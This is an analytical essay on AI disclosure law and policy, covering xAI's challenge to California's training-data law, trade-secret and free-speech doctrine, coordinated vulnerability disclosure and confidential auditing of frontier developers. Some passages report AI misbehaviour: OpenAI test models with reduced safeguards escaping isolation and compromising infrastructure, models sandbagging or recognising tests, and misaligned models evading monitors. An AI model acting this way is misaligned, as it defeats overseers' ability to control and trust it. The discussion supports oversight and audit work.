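xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts this objection at full strength. In it, Elon Musk's company, which develops the Grok models, asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's law on training data. One of its examples is legal data. Any developer can collect material from the courts' own websites, but one may also find less obvious sources or assemble a private collection of briefs, and its model may answer legal questions better as a result. A rival that learned of the source would go and get it. A rival that learned the size of the collection could see where its own fell short, and one that knew how xAI cleans its data would know what xAI thinks makes a model better.

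Inventors who want a patent also have to publish, but in return they get about twenty years of exclusive use. A disclosure law offers nothing comparable, so a company that expects to lose exclusive use of its discoveries has less reason to pay for research.

The same reasoning applies to safety work. Suppose a company spends a year designing a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If the company has to publish the test, a careless rival gets it for free. The public is better off if the rival uses it, which is not true of a recipe for a better chatbot. But the company has still lost its advantage and may spend less on the next test.

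xAI also objects that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects a decision to stay silent, and the Supreme Court has extended that protection to facts a speaker would rather not state. xAI argued that California wanted the disclosures in order to find data it considers biased, and so to influence what models say. If that were right, the state would be using a disclosure duty to press for changes in speech that it could not order directly.

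### xAI v. Bonta

AB 2013 applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, free or for payment, and it reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download, as Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics:

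- the sources or owners of the data
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range or estimate if the dataset keeps changing
- the types of data points
- whether the data include copyrighted or other protected material
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
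- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- the period of collection
- the dates of first use
- any use of synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially

The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

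xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets, and in January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop enforcement against it while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims. First, California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. Second, the state was compelling its speech. Third, the law was too vague to follow, because it doesn't define "dataset" and leaves a developer to guess whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages.

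Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, in an order that PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes in detail. xAI won only on its right to sue. The company faced a credible threat of enforcement because it had complied only partly with the law and the state would not rule out enforcing it.

The property claim failed because xAI had said too little about its own datasets. Its complaint described how datasets can give developers an edge, but did not allege that xAI's sources were unique, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that such details could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency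 Law* (2026). Describing a secret in order to protect it could reveal it, though courts often let litigants file such details under seal.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. Commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than political speech. He did not believe xAI's argument that no consumer could use facts about training data, but he left open whether California was demanding more than it needed. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on speech, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win. He answered the vagueness claim by noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

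### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), where the secrets were largely safety data. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their health and environmental studies before they could sell a product. The agency could publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' applications.

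The Court divided Monsanto's claims by when the data was submitted. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed the confidentiality of designated trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the statute explicitly provided for disclosure. A company that submitted data under those terms knew them and accepted them in exchange for a licence, so it had no claim.

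xAI says it began building its datasets in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. The law's retroactivity could strengthen xAI's case, as Sokhansanj notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). The same argument would help much less against SB 53, because a developer that designs a safety test in 2026 already knows what it will have to publish about the model.

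In a footnote that matters even more for safety disclosures, the Monsanto Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the edge it gives over competitors. If publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses money because customers value the product less, which is not the taking of a trade secret. On this reasoning, a developer has no property right to withhold how often its chatbot mishandles conversations with suicidal teenagers.

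The Supreme Court has since limited the idea that the government can take a company's property in exchange for permission to sell its product. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the government wanted part of raisin growers' crops as a condition of selling the rest, and cited Monsanto to defend this. The Court replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is much closer to the pesticide, but the comparison is harder to make for an image generator whose developer has to list its data sources under AB 2013.

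Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002) is the best precedent for companies that object to disclosure. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and planned to publish the lists where that could benefit public health. The federal appeals court for New England held that this would take the companies' trade secrets. xAI relies on a passage saying that a state which destroys valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect." Massachusetts demanded the full list of ingredients when a finding about health might have served smokers better. A safety law that demanded a full account of a model's training could fail for the same reason.

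Courts usually judge such claims with a test from a 1978 case, Penn Central, which weighs the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI argues that courts need not weigh these factors, because publishing a trade secret destroys the owner's right to keep others out, which is the essence of a trade secret. If the courts agreed, advance notice and a good public purpose would count for much less. States would have to pay for nearly every secret they made a company publish, or let companies leave the secrets out.

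### When disclosure compels speech

The free speech objection is a larger threat to AI safety laws than the trade secret objection, because letting companies redact their secrets does not resolve it. A company can object on free speech grounds to publishing a fact even if no rival could use it.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail that test. Under the intermediate test from Central Hudson (1980), which Bernal used, a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme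 Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. Under Zauderer, a state may compel disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show where the boundary may lie. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Answering would have revealed a company's opinions on politically charged questions, so the court applied strict scrutiny. In Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi (2025), the court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about their prices. It treated the reports as commercial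 speech because they gave buyers facts about products in a market where sellers know far more, even though no company would have volunteered the reports.

Incident counts, test scores and the names of outside evaluators resemble Oregon's price data. Summaries of catastrophic risk are a less certain case. People disagree about whether such risks are real, so a developer might argue that SB 53 forces it to take a side. But SB 53 lets the company describe its own assessment in its own words, which would weaken that argument. A child protection plan could be closer to the disclosures in X Corp. if the company had to explain how its chatbot handles conversations about sex or gender, because the answers would reveal the company's views on contested subjects.

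A ruling on California's climate disclosure laws suggests that this distinction may matter. The companies argued that the laws compelled speech, and at a January hearing the two sides debated whether the disclosures were purely factual and uncontroversial, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports. If the court was separating measurements from judgements about the future, requiring a developer to disclose its incident count is more likely to survive a free speech challenge than requiring it to disclose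 its risk assessment.

### The appeal

xAI appealed in March 2026. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The company argues that commercial speech covers only offers to do business, and that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. It compares AB 2013 to the law in X Corp., and distinguishes Stolfi because Oregon's drug companies report to an agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public. In its September reply, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

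California answers that the summaries are factual product information that is useful for comparing systems and judging where their biases or limits might come from. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state as saying that the law serves "an important governmental interest." The state also says that xAI still hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal.

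Several groups filed briefs on California's side in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and notes that xAI's own lawyers likened training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The group has a good reply on economic motive: food companies don't want to advertise saturated fat, and disclosure laws exist largely because sellers prefer to keep such facts quiet. It is less convincing when it dismisses the difference between Oregon's law and California's. Oregon's agency can withhold a trade secret before anything becomes public. That may not change what counts as commercial speech, but it matters for property rights.

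The Knight First Amendment Institute is usually suspicious of government control over speech, but it supports courts reviewing laws less strictly when those laws give people accurate information about commercial products. It sees no undue burden on xAI's speech.

AI researchers and two policy groups connected training data directly to safety. They told the court that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that a test's questions were in the model's training data, which makes its score meaningless. One of the two groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for biological and other weapons. The group's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*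 (2026) points out that without data transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. That is a good reason to want the information, though a high-level summary may be too general to provide it.

The judges heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question since the law's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused his proceedings in the meantime, and the duty to publish remains in force.

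For safety laws, the court's reasoning will matter more than which side wins. If xAI loses only because its evidence was thin, SB 53 will be no more secure against legal challenge than before. If the court applies Zauderer, most factual safety disclosures should survive. An intermediate test would require states to justify each item they ask for, and SB 53's use of summaries would help its defense. Applying strict scrutiny to compelled product facts would put SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act at risk, and Sokhansanj warns that xAI's argument would also apply to ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosures. The Supreme Court could also change the rules, as an application to put Stolfi on hold was pending there in July.

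### What secrecy cost Eric Loomis

Secrecy also does harm, and the person harmed may never have agreed to it. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. The report rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison.

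Loomis could not find out how the software had reached that result because its maker, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed each factor. Loomis appealed, arguing that this violated his right to due process. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the decision. But the court required future reports to warn judges that the formula was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

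Loomis could therefore correct a wrong answer, but he couldn't show that the formula gave too much weight to an accurate answer. Similarly, judges learned from the warnings that the score might be unreliable, but not how far to discount it.

Loomis faced prison, so he had a stronger claim to an explanation than a customer choosing a chatbot, but even he didn't need the COMPAS formula published. A court could have let his lawyers and an expert examine it under a confidentiality order. xAI cites such orders from copyright cases as proof that training data are valuable secrets, but the orders also show that an opponent can examine a secret without making it public. A published validation study would have helped Loomis too, and its error rates would not have let a rival rebuild COMPAS.

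### Redaction, and who checks it

Legislators usually try to settle the conflict by letting companies redact. Under SB 53, a developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

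Utah's HB 286 would likewise have let companies redact text on permitted grounds, including trade secrets, if they described and justified the redactions and kept the unredacted text for five years. The bill would have applied these rules to child protection plans as well as frontier safety frameworks, but they ought to permit much less redaction in the plans. A frontier safety framework covers matters such as protection against theft, where some secrecy is clearly sensible. A child protection plan consists mostly of promises about age checks, parental controls and responses to self-harm. A rival could learn little from these that it couldn't learn by opening an account, though a company might reasonably hide the exact signals it uses to detect children who lie about their age.

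AB 2013, the law on training data, has no redaction clause, and xAI complains that it gives companies no way to designate information as confidential. SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, has such a clause, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve" that reduces the law's exposure to takings claims. In this respect SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013, even though it requires disclosures on more sensitive subjects.

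Under SB 53, a developer can make redactions without anyone's approval. It decides what counts as a trade secret and writes the justification. The Attorney General could treat an unjustified redaction as a failure to publish what the act requires, and the evidence should still exist because the developer must keep the original. But an official would first need a reason to suspect the redaction, and the only clue may be the company's own description of what it removed. Companies will tend to redact generously, because publishing a secret can mean losing it for good, while redacting too much risks at most a later dispute.

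Under Oregon's drug-price law, by contrast, companies send the full information to a state agency, which publishes everything except confidential trade secrets, so an official sees the material before it is withheld. Illinois will have a partial check from 2028, when auditors start to receive the unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor could apply the reasoning in Monsanto's footnote and ask whether a rival could use the redacted passage to improve its own product. If the passage would only make customers think less of the company, trade secrecy does not justify removing it.

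### Which disclosures would help a rival

The objection is much stronger for some documents than for others. The table gives a rough ordering by what a competitor could gain.

| Disclosure | What a rival could do with it | Likely gain to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of safety incidents | Criticise the company in its advertising | Almost none |
| Promises in a safety framework or child protection plan | Copy the policy | Small |
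| Test results for a released model | Compare them with its own; it can run many tests itself | Small |
| Broad categories of training data | Confirm what it already assumes | Small |
| Outline of a test method | Save some design work | Moderate |
| Full test questions and scoring rules | Use the test free of charge, or train a model to pass it | Moderate to large |
| Names and sizes of unusual datasets | Find and acquire the same data | Large |
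| Data recipe: sources, proportions, filters and cleaning steps | Reproduce much of what makes the model good | Very large |

Most of what SB 53 makes public is in the upper half. AB 2013 could fall in either half, depending on how much detail "high-level" turns out to require. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries, and OpenAI's summary groups its data by broad source, such as public material, partnerships and users. If the Attorney General accepts summaries like these, xAI will have difficulty showing that the law takes anything of value.

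xAI's own brief supports publishing test results. It argues that tests of what a model does are far more useful to consumers than lists of what went into it, and says that it publishes model cards for this reason, with results on political bias and on how its models respond when asked for a wrong answer. The company made that argument to defeat a law about data, and its speech claim would still let it stop publishing the cards whenever it liked. But it is difficult to argue that results are what customers need and also that results are too valuable to reveal.

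Test designs are the hardest case. Reviewers need to know the method behind a score, but a company that publishes every question gives away its work and lets other developers train their models on the test. Publishing the method, a few sample questions and the full results would protect most of the investment. The company could release the remaining questions once it had replaced the test.

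## The objection from security

If a company publishes all its test questions about biological weapons, rivals can use its work, but the bigger problem may be readers who want to build such a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as a transparency-security trade-off, in which openness supports accountability, trust and collaboration, while secrecy protects against people who would use the information to do harm. A company's willingness to publish doesn't settle whether it should, because it can give up its own trade secrets but can't consent to a risk on behalf of the people who might be hurt.

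### Four ways publication could do harm

Publication can show attackers where safeguards are weak. If a system card states which kinds of request a model's filters miss most often, or what makes the company's monitoring flag a conversation, attackers can use that information to evade those safeguards.

Disclosure can also spread dangerous knowledge. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a developer has to ask it about the difficult steps and know the right answers. Publishing those questions and answers would give readers part of a guide to making one.

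Publishing a test also reduces its value. Developers can train a model on it, deliberately or accidentally, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If either happens, the score is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Finally, a safety report can reveal how much progress a developer has made. A rival that learns of a big advance may cut its own testing short to catch up, and a hostile state learns which company is worth stealing from.

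This last harm is harder to prevent by redaction than the others. The danger in a report on safeguards, pathogens or test design is mostly in the details, so a company can often remove them and still publish its conclusion. But if the conclusion is that an unreleased model can do most of a researcher's job, publishing it gives the rival the information it wants.

### What computer security learned about secrecy

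Security researchers have argued about publication for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing a cipher means redesigning it and distributing the new version. More generally, a system should rely on few secrets, and those secrets should be easy to change.

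*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) applies similar reasoning to system cards, under the slogan "open design and closed exploit details." Companies would publish a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but share attack prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. This division seems sensible, but the analogy with ciphers is imperfect, because a good cipher's security rests entirely on its key and a chatbot's safeguards have no key. Kerckhoffs's principle gives developers a goal, but it doesn't show that today's safeguards would still work if fully described.

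The closer precedent is the treatment of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. The security expert Bruce Schneier gives the history in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Researchers at first reported flaws privately, and software companies ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, companies called it "theoretical." Companies started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published the full details. Schneier argues that flaws hurt users much more than they hurt the company, so the company treats them as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem worse.

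The two sides eventually compromised on what people now call coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and the public later. CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports, describes the aim in its *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as letting defenders act without giving attackers a greater advantage. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, but sooner if attackers are already using the flaw and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

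AI has now shortened these timetables. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users up to 30 more to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the extra 30 days would end at once and that the 90 days would fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Attackers with language models are more likely to find the same flaw independently, and can work out what a patch repairs almost as soon as it is released. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for cutting the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027.

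Even a vague warning may now be enough for someone to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about and whose AI agents found it before the public patch came out. A safety report that names the area where a safeguard is weakest could likewise help attackers find the weakness, even if the report omits every technical detail.

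Coordinated disclosure also puts pressure on the company, because the person who finds a software flaw usually works outside it and can publish if it does nothing. Schneier thinks the arrangement works only while that threat is real. A developer writing about its own model faces no such threat. If it postpones publication until a problem is fixed, and nobody outside knows about the problem, it can postpone indefinitely.

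### Why AI may differ from software

AI researchers borrowed the software argument early. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure." Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and released it to show that withholding it was futile.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against applying the software argument to AI. They first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone," where they are skilled enough to apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether defenders already knew, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how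 easily it would spread.

On this analysis, the case for disclosure is strong for software vulnerabilities. Attackers can often find them unaided, and programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. The case is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The case for publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been weaker still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help other countries build shelters.

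Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix, as those in physical locks are, rather than ones that can be patched like software. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They argued tentatively that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

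They were considering research results, code and models, which are far more useful to an attacker than most safety reports. They also left the other benefits of openness out of their calculation, though they noted that it lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, which is necessary for holding the laboratories to account.

Under this framework, the risk of publishing a safety report depends on how the model is released and what the report contains. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a filter for every user at once, much as a website's operator can, so a report published after the repair does little damage. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and a weakness in those remains useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs them. But attackers can study a downloaded model without any report. Test material on pathogens resembles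 the centrifuge design, because no later repair makes the knowledge harmless.

### Models that developers use internally

The trade-off is sharpest for a company's internal use of its models, which outsiders can examine only if the company lets them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) go through the trade-off item by item. They look at models doing "privileged tasks," such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can use the same models.

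| Category | Examples of disclosures | Main benefit | Main risks | How to lower them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research benchmarks; share of internal computing the models use; relation to public models | Outsiders can spot a jump in ability | Reveals strategy; rivals may speed up | Tell auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish normalised figures |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work unsteered; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Shows how serious an accident could be | Reveals how the company works; bad publicity | General summary in public; specifics to trusted third parties |
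| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; results of attempts to defeat it; scores on misalignment tests | Evidence that safeguards exist and work | Exposes weak points; bad publicity | Redact; share sensitive documents through secure channels |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows whether the rules are adequate | Embarrassment; may discourage the company from looking for problems | General summary in public; confidential reviews |

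Much of the risk column is unrelated to security. Bad publicity for letting models run unsupervised is close to the purpose of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues also concede that no summary can stop a regulator from finding a company's practices worrying. The security risks are that rivals will race and that attackers will learn about safeguards.

They distinguish between two kinds of safeguards. Describing training methods that shape a model's general behaviour usually reveals no specific weakness, so companies can do it fairly freely. Monitors and classifiers, which catch particular violations, are riskier to describe, partly because a misaligned model might itself use the description to evade them. A full list of the behaviours a company watches for also reveals which ones it doesn't monitor.

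Their main example of scrutiny happened without publication. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A malicious attacker with the same access might have found them too. But OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents, so not everything about the subject needs to be secret.

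Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changes significantly, with a public summary and a fuller private version. They prioritise four items: the worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that human experts review. They suggest that a fuller version of the human-review figure, which would also count defects, might belong in private reports because it could reveal gaps in oversight. Outside readers would probably find that version the most informative number in the report.

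### Narrower claims when the evidence stays private

A company that keeps its evidence secret could also claim less about its model's safety. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) bases a proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on this idea. It criticises an "evidential inversion" in which researchers can usually rerun an ordinary benchmark result, but seldom the tests behind a claim that a model is safe enough to release. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but important sections remained redacted and third parties couldn't reproduce the central results.

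Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper and assign each one to a tier. By default, they would publish the prompts, code and scoring rules. If publishing these would create a material risk, they would show the evidence to a confidential panel, which would publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the claim. If the panel couldn't see the evidence either, the claim could stay in the paper as context, but could no longer support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

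In an invented example, a submission's authors claim that a model gives less than a medium level of help with weapons on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts the claim with three caveats: the automated judge disagreed with human markers on about 8% of a sample, nobody tested the model with agent tools, and nobody checked whether the model could tell it was being tested. A second claim, that training raised refusals on a public test set from 71% to 94%, needs no panel because anyone can rerun the test. The authors also report that incidents did not get worse over 90 days of use, but they can't use this to justify a release because no one else has seen the data.

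The panel's caveats are useful because an ordinary reader learns much more from them than from "passed," and they reveal nothing about weapons. But the pilot's capacity is a problem, since it would take at most five papers per conference cycle. Panel members might also leak material or sympathise too much with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would address these risks with fixed terms, access logs and rules on conflicts of interest.

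A conference can't control what companies put in system cards, and a developer that disliked the rule could publish elsewhere. But a law could apply the same principle by requiring a company to state, next to each safety claim, who outside the company has seen the evidence.

### What each remedy costs the reader

Delaying publication withholds the least from readers in the long run, because the company eventually publishes everything. But companies replace their models within months, so a reader who waits a year may be checking a product that nobody uses. The delay also needs a fixed end date, for the reason Schneier gives about vendors. A company can make the delay more trustworthy by publishing a digital fingerprint of its test files at the start, so readers can later confirm that the company didn't alter the files. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports mention any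 such cryptographic commitment and explain how the evaluators decided which sensitive details to disclose.

A summary reaches readers on time, but they can't use it to rerun the evaluations, and the company chooses what goes into it. How much that matters depends on the level of detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of information a company might give evaluators about its safeguards. At the minimal level, they get a list of safety mechanisms and the categories of incident that the company tracks. At the substantial level, they also learn about the filters and how well those filters classify requests. Only the comprehensive level includes filter thresholds, classifier weights and the safety training data. A public summary at the minimal level lets readers confirm that a company claims to have a filter, but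 not whether the filter works.

Tiered access gives sensitive material to people who can check it properly, and everyone else has to trust them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which tests how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. They published the method and results but restricted the prompts, templates and code to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, partly to stop developers from tuning models to the test and partly to avoid helping attackers.

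The arrangement protects readers only if somebody uses the access. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim. The study was a small pilot in which one person did all the coding, but it suggests that a right to inspect could easily go unused.

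Publishing conclusions without methods demands the most trust, because readers can judge only the reputation of whoever reached the conclusions. This makes it a poor choice when the company is reporting on itself. An outside evaluator can do a little better by describing what was withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the AI agents that four developers use internally, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but it addresses the worry that METR left out something decisive without saying so.

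### How strong the evidence of harm is

There is little direct evidence that safety documents cause harm. Charnock and colleagues describe what attackers, thieves or rivals could do with a disclosure, but give no case in which any of them did so. The harms that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss come from research and tools, such as the speech generator used in the telephone fraud. The best recent evidence concerns software, where attackers now exploit published information very quickly. It suggests that attackers would soon use a safety report that described a specific, unrepaired weakness.

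A lack of known cases of attackers using published information would not be very reassuring, since attackers rarely explain where they got an idea and companies already leave out the most sensitive details. The objection is a weak reason to withhold a whole report, but it is convincing for weapons test material and exact filter settings, where one malicious reader could do great damage and the public gains little from the specifics.

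The security objection is weaker still for child-safety results. Some material deserves protection, such as test conversations that an abuser could copy, but failure rates don't need the same protection. A table showing which chatbot most often sexualises conversations with minors might point an abuser to the worst one, but he could find it himself by opening a few accounts. A parent can't estimate a failure rate from one child's conversations. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, only the attacker would have the knowledge without publication. Maple and colleagues reported that the models they tested produced unsafe responses about child sexual exploitation more often under attack, but they released none of the attack prompts.

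Incident counts reveal even less about method. California keeps incident reports confidential partly for public safety. That is a good reason to withhold how a model escaped its controls until the developer has fixed the flaw, but a weak reason to withhold how many incidents each company had. A count could occasionally create a risk, for example by alerting criminals that a stolen model is in circulation, but publishing it a few months late would remove most of that risk.

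## The case for confidential inspection by experts

An expert who has signed a secrecy agreement can read most of what a developer would remove from a public report, including weapons tests and filter settings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, argues that public documents alone can't give people well-founded trust in a developer, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. It recommends that independent auditors examine those details and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as accountants do with a company's books.

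Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the proposal. Another co-author, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the California report that calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability. Co-authors did not have to endorse every claim in the paper, but his work on both documents suggests that their positions are compatible.

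### What a true report can leave out

A system card describes one model at one time, so every sentence in it can be true even though the company as a whole is much riskier than a reader of the card would think. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from a part an abstraction error. The company may have tested its public model thoroughly while its staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. It may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. And however well the company guards its public service, a thief who steals poorly protected model weights can run the model without any of the filters.

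OpenAI has had an accident of this kind. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers could not have learned about that danger from refusal rates for the public product, even if those rates were accurate.

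Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal models and how its staff make decisions. The audits would cover misuse, accidents and theft, as well as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm. SB 53 leaves out those last two risks, though California's SB 1119 covers child-safety audits separately. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time, partly because a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test, and detecting this may require examining its internal workings.

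Few evaluators have anything like this access. As of December 2025, most had only the same access as the public, and perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit could mean three weeks of testing through a programming interface or several years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell the difference. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

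| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its chains of thought; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements, and that its practice matches its documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Also samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, and interviews across the company | That the parts nobody sampled are similar, and that the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
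| AAL-3, high | All models and their weights, training data, relevant staff, and major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident records from the hardware, and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

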